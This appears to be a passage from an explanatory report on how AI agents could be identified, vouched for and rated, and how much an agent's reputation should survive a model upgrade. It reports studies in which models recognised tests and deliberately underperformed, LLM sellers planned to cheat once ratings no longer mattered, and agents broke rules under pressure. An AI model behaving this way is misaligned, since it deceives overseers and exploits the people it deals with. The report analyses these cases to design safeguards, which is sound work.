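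ANS also isn't an official internet standard, because its drafts have no formal standing at the IETF, which sets those standards. Three of the five people on the first ANS steering committee work for GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The project must hold an election within a year, after which no company may have half the seats or more.

KYA-OS is at an earlier stage, and evidence of everyday use is hard to find. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated the framework in March 2026. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) described a task force working on the specification and prototypes, along with early demonstrations in which agents bought things for consumers.

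Systems for use inside organisations are the furthest along. InformatiqueNews' *DNS-AID transforme le DNS en annuaire pour agents IA* reports that Amazon's AgentCore Identity has been generally available since October 2025, and that Microsoft and Google offer their own ways to manage agents. Their availability doesn't show how many customers use them.

### A web of trust for agents

Ben's assistant can't use any of these designs to find out whether the booking agent does good work. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a web of trust that would help. After checking an agent's finished job, the client signs a credential stating what the agent did, when, and to what specification. The agent builds up a portfolio of these credentials. A client who needs a legal document translated can then look for credentials in that kind of work from an issuer it respects, instead of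 relying on a general score.

An agent's authority grows with its track record. A new agent might have a low limit on each transaction and need a person's approval, while an established one could work with little supervision. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

Limiting each credential to a context fixes a weakness of PGP signatures, which didn't show what the signer had checked. It also makes it harder for an agent to look impressive by doing only easy jobs, because the credentials show what the jobs were. But clients can be false identities too, so Ben's assistant still has to start from issuers it already trusts. Tomašev and colleagues list false identities among the dangers and suggest that an AI consortium could issue credentials. However, such a consortium would have much the same power as a certificate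 authority.

Giving an agent more authority as it completes jobs also gives a dishonest owner a reason to behave well until the agent can steal more. Suppose an agent may handle $50 at first and $1,000 after 20 successful jobs, and its owner loses $10 on each honest job. The owner can then spend $200 for a chance to steal $1,000. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents put down a deposit, which in this example should be at least $1,000.

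Somebody also has to answer for failures in a long chain. Ana has no agreement with the booking agent, so under this proposal her assistant checks the booking agent's work and remains responsible for it. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. This would help Ana only if her assistant's supplier had agreed to pay, since the assistant has no money of its own.

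Nobody seems to have tested this web of trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework but reports no experiments, and Prakash notes that the permission tokens it proposes haven't been implemented. He tested a similar kind of token, but his tests don't show whether signed credentials would help clients choose better agents, or how quickly an agent's authority should expand.

### Identity and intent

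Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity layer will show people who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Courtney and colleagues accept this limit for ANS, which leaves the assessment of an agent's conduct to outside auditors and scoring services. Every check on the tricked booking agent, for example, would correctly show that it was acting for Ana. Ana herself may not know what her assistant will do. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models recognised that researchers were testing them, or deliberately did worse on a test.

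Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues that people need to know which software is handling their data, who is behind it and whether the user authorised it. He cites researchers who found that between 12% and 20% of the add-ons in public collections for AI agents were malicious. Since filters will miss some of these, he favours public registries of trustworthy software. Riley runs an organisation that has built such a registry, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on that particular registry.

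Reyzelman's objection is a good reason not to treat a verified agent as safe, but Ben still needs to identify agents. He can't block an agent, ask Ana to revoke its grant or claim money from its operator unless he knows which agent it was and who runs it. To claim money, he also has to be able to reach the operator. A cheat could buy a domain with a stolen card and prove control of it, leaving Ben with a verified name but nobody to sue. His assistant should therefore ask a stranger's agent for payment in advance, even if its identity is verified. If Ana's agent makes an unusual request, the assistant can ask Ana to confirm it.

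## Whether an AI agent's reputation survives an upgrade

Ana's AI assistant sent Ben accurate payment requests for six months before its supplier replaced the model. The assistant's name, key and delegation chains are still valid, but Ben has to decide how much to rely on the old model's record when judging requests from the new one.

A supplier can change an agent's model, instructions or tools. A new calendar tool may cause mistakes about dates without making the agent less honest. A new instruction to get Ana the best possible price could make the agent less honest with Ben but no worse at arithmetic.

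### What the old record still predicts

Suppose Ben has had 100 dealings with Ana's assistant. It got the date wrong twice and never cheated him. Ben has 98 successes and 2 failures by which to judge its competence. He has less evidence about its honesty, because a dealing reveals little about honesty unless the assistant could have gained something for Ana by cheating. If only five dealings offered such a chance, Ben has five observations of its honesty.

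The competence record will often carry over, because a newer model is usually at least as good at ordinary tasks, though it may be worse at a particular one. The conduct record is less likely to carry over. Perhaps the old assistant never padded an invoice because Ben would have noticed. If the new one could do it undetected, that reason for the clean record no longer applies. Ana may also give a more capable assistant jobs that its record doesn't cover, such as negotiating a lease.

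Some of the record is evidence about Ana, and the upgrade hasn't changed that evidence. This would include her refunding Ben promptly after both wrong dates, if she did.

### Discounting the record

A common way to turn a record into a score is the beta reputation formula. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites its source, a 2002 conference paper by Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail. With r good dealings and s bad ones, the score is

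(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any dealings, Ben considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for the assistant. The score is the average of those rates, weighted by how well each fits the record. With 98 good dealings and 2 bad ones, the score is 99/102, or about 0.97.

After an upgrade, Ben can keep only part of the record. If he keeps a tenth, r becomes 9.8 and s becomes 0.2, and the score is 10.8/12, or 0.90. If he discards everything, the score is 1/2. The table also shows the scores if the upgraded assistant then gets five of its next ten dealings wrong.

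| Share of the record kept | Score after the upgrade | Score after ten more dealings, five of them bad | Good dealings in a row needed to return to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0 |
| A tenth | 0.90 | 0.72 | 29 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 |

If an agent keeps its whole record after an upgrade, a failure rate of one in two barely shows in its score. If it keeps a tenth, the score reacts quickly, but an honest agent needs almost as many dealings to recover as it would after a full reset. The main advantage over a reset is that others don't treat the agent as a stranger while it recovers.

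To choose the share, Ben can ask how likely it is that the upgrade changed nothing he cares about. If he thinks the chance is 85%, and would know nothing about the agent's reliability if something had changed, his estimate is 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.90, the same result as keeping a tenth. He should discount much less for a corrected spelling in the instructions than for a new model. Any notes he has on earlier upgrades would help.

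The choice matters most when a mistake is expensive. If a good booking is worth $10 to Ben and a bad one costs him $180, he needs a score of at least 180/190, or about 0.95, so he would accept the assistant's word at 0.97 and refuse it at 0.90. He should also discount conduct separately. Five honest dealings give 6/7, or 0.86, but counting each at a tenth of its weight gives 0.60. Even the full record contains no evidence about leases.

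### How much behaviour changes with the model

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the model and reloads everything else. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure, then tested them on 96 workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each scenario, they asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, had it choose what to do, and then objected to its choice. With repeats and comparison conditions, this came to 5,760 runs.

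In every run, all three models promised to follow the rules. After the objection, Gemma4-31B followed them in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Gemma's rate was statistically distinguishable from the other two, though only just from DeepSeek's, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not distinguishable from chance.

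A drop from 97.1% to 93.8% means that the agent breaks the rules about twice as often. Asking the agent whether it still follows them would not have revealed this. It also didn't help to add a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not.

The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no reliable difference to the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have scored below GLM. So testing a model on its own may not predict how Ana's assistant behaves with her instructions loaded.

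These swaps were between models from different companies, which may differ more than two versions of one product. But Kang and colleagues also cite Chen and others, who found substantial changes between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Memory can also be a problem. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points when a different model read notes that an agent had compressed into ordinary language, while notes in a fixed format transferred reliably.

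### A hundred copies of one model

Ben might ask other people's agents what they think of the upgraded assistant. If 100 agents vouch for it but all run the same model, they are likely to share that model's mistakes.

A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n opinions have errors with correlation ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as accurate as the average of

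n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. This follows because correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 100/50.5, or about 2. A million copies would still count as only 2, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Five agents with ρ = 0.1 would count as 3.6, so Ben would learn more from them than from the hundred copies.

The beta formula gives a score of 0.99 if the vouches count as 100 good reports, but 0.75 if they count as two. The value 0.5 is an illustration, and the right value depends on the question. Copies of one model can report quite independently on whether 100 separate parcels arrived, but not on whether a piece of code is safe.

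Because copies are similar, Carla's dealings with another copy of the new version can also help Ben judge Ana's. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), agents multiply second-hand counts by a weight before adding them to their own, so that other agents' reports can't overwhelm what an agent has seen for itself. If Ben has had 4 good dealings since the upgrade and Carla reports 40, a weight of 0.2 adds 8 to his count, for a total of 12, and raises his score from 0.83 to 0.93. He should use a low weight if Carla's copy has different instructions and tools.

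### Certificates that lapse when tools change

Ben can't discount a record if he doesn't know that anything has changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that stop working when an agent's tools change. Each certificate names the agent's model and contains a digest of its list of tools, including their versions, permissions and, where available, code. When the agent requests access to something, the checking software recomputes the digest from the agent's current tools. If the digests differ, the software refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

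Zhou assumes an attacker who controls the network, can take over some agents and create others, and can quietly give an agent new tools. The attacker can't forge signatures, find two inputs with the same digest, or corrupt the people and organisations at the top of the chain.

Checking a certificate took about 0.1 milliseconds. In a trial with five agents working together, the whole system, including a signed log of their exchanges, added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute job. It caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. The system is therefore fast enough to use, but seven attacks chosen by its designer are weak evidence of how well it would catch attacks chosen by others.

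For closed-source tools, the digest covers only the public description, so a supplier can rewrite the tool behind it without changing the digest. Similarly, a company can change a model it runs on its own servers without changing the certificate, which records only the version the company declares. Zhou's answer is to rerun old requests on the declared model and compare the outputs, but how well this works depends on the model. On average, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of characters and those from Kimi K2.5 in only 16.9%, compared with 11.4% for answers from different models. The comparison also requires continued access to the declared version.

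A change to the user's instructions or the agent's memory leaves the certificate valid. To reduce paperwork, Zhou suggests letting a certificate cover a range of tool versions, which would also let some updates through unnoticed. A lapsed certificate shows only that something has changed, so Ben still has to find out whether the change matters.

### ERC-8004's public registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries:

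- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' feedback as a number with up to two labels.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

An agent's identity in this system is a token, and its owner can sell it or change the description linked to it. The feedback stays with the token, so a buyer could put different software behind a good record. A feedback file has to give the agent, the client, the time and the score, but it doesn't have to give the model version, so a reader who wanted to discount feedback from before an upgrade would have to find the upgrade date elsewhere.

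*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
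| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A hundred positive reviews cost 27 cents at the Base price. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another account. *AgentValve* (2026) reports from the same data that more than 98% of feedback records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

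A single rating can also distort a simple average of the scores, because the registry sets almost no limit on their size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Even averaging honest scores can be meaningless, since some reviewers use the field for a rating out of 5 and others for revenue in dollars. ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging everyone's feedback, and users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers didn't yet exist, and that nobody had deployed the validation registry on the main networks.

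The latest count, from an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is 530,266 agent registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 feedback entries from only 21,872 addresses, as of 1 September 2026. On one small blockchain, a single address had written all the feedback. Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways of inflating the registrations. On some blockchains, many addresses register about one agent each, and on others, a few addresses register dozens each. Limiting registrations per address would stop only the second.

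*AgentValve* proposes limiting how much trust honest agents extend to any cluster of accounts, so that adding false identities to the cluster gains nothing. Advogato limited its supply of trust on the same principle. Such a limit would help against fake reviewers, but not when an agent's record is genuine and the software that earned it has since been replaced.

### Separate records for separate work

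*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Each card gives more weight to recent results and to results that passed a stricter check.

In their example, somebody needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and automated tests checked the results. It has also done ten security tasks, checked only by automated scanners. Agent β has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, and human experts reviewed them. A single score would favour α, but β wins on the security cards because an expert's review is better evidence than a scanner's. The system could still consider α if α put down a larger deposit, or start α on security work with less at stake.

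Like the credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose, these cards would let Ben keep an agent's record on dates apart from its record on leases. But they don't solve the problem of upgrades, because each entry records the agent, the task, the kind of check, the result and the date, but not the version. Giving more weight to recent results makes old evidence fade gradually, whereas an upgrade can make it obsolete immediately. Adding the version to each entry would be a simple improvement. Chishti and colleagues present a concept, report no tests and leave open how to measure the strength of a check.

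### How language models handle reputation

A reputation keeps an agent honest only if others act on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played both experts and their customers, and the experts knew more about what the customers needed. When customers could see an expert's reputation, experts instructed to favour overall efficiency undertreated and overcharged them less, but sold them more unnecessary treatment. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the customers didn't punish them.

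*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt, even though none had been told to cheat. Far fewer planned to exploit differences in the value of deals (23%) or the delay before ratings catch up (16%). The experiment measured the sellers' intentions, which may overstate what they would have done. Still, it suggests that a model can look honest for as long as it benefits from a good reputation.

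Models also differ in how they treat their partners. *SODE* (2026) measured how much small models distinguish between kinds of partner in repeated games. Qwen3-8B scored 0.53 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.12. An upgrade to Ben's assistant could therefore change whom it trusts, even if nobody else's agent has changed.

Tests of how buyers' agents respond to fake ratings are harder to find. The records on ERC-8004 suggest that these agents would encounter many fake ratings.

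### Reset, discount or re-test

Discarding the record after every upgrade is the safest policy for Ben's next dealing, but it wastes evidence. If he deals with the assistant four times a month and its supplier changes the model every three months, he has 12 dealings with each version. Even if all 12 are good, the score never rises above 13/14, or 0.93.

A full reset would also give owners a reason to delay or hide upgrades. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that abandons its identity after misconduct and returns under a new one, losing both its score and the depth of its record. A reset imposes the same loss on an honest owner who installs a security fix. If owners know the upgrade date, they also have less reason to prevent misconduct in the weeks before it, because the reset will erase any damage to the agent's reputation. Ben can reduce this problem by keeping a record of the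 owner that survives the reset.

Discounting weakens these incentives and needs no tests, but the size of the discount is a guess. Discounting suits dealings in which a mistake would do Ben little harm, such as agreeing on dates.

When more is at stake, the agent should pass new tests before it regains its authority. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and require fresh checks. Kang and colleagues' results show that the tests should measure what the agent does under pressure, with its real instructions and memory loaded, rather than what it says it will do.

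Such tests take many runs. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, Ben can be 99% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), a bound Zhou uses to detect substituted models. The bound is about 9% after 50 tests, 2.3% after 200 and 0.9% after 500. Requiring a perfect result would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails 3% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, so a sensible rule would use more tests and allow a few failures. The bound assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and that the agent behaves the same when it recognises a test, which some models don't.

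Ben can't run 500 tests every time Ana's assistant changes. The supplier could run them once for all its customers, but it has an interest in the result, and its tests wouldn't include Ana's instructions. An independent tester could cover the common configurations, and Ben could then try a few cases of his own. Until he has the results, his assistant can keep arranging dates with Ana's and ask Ana herself to confirm any payment.
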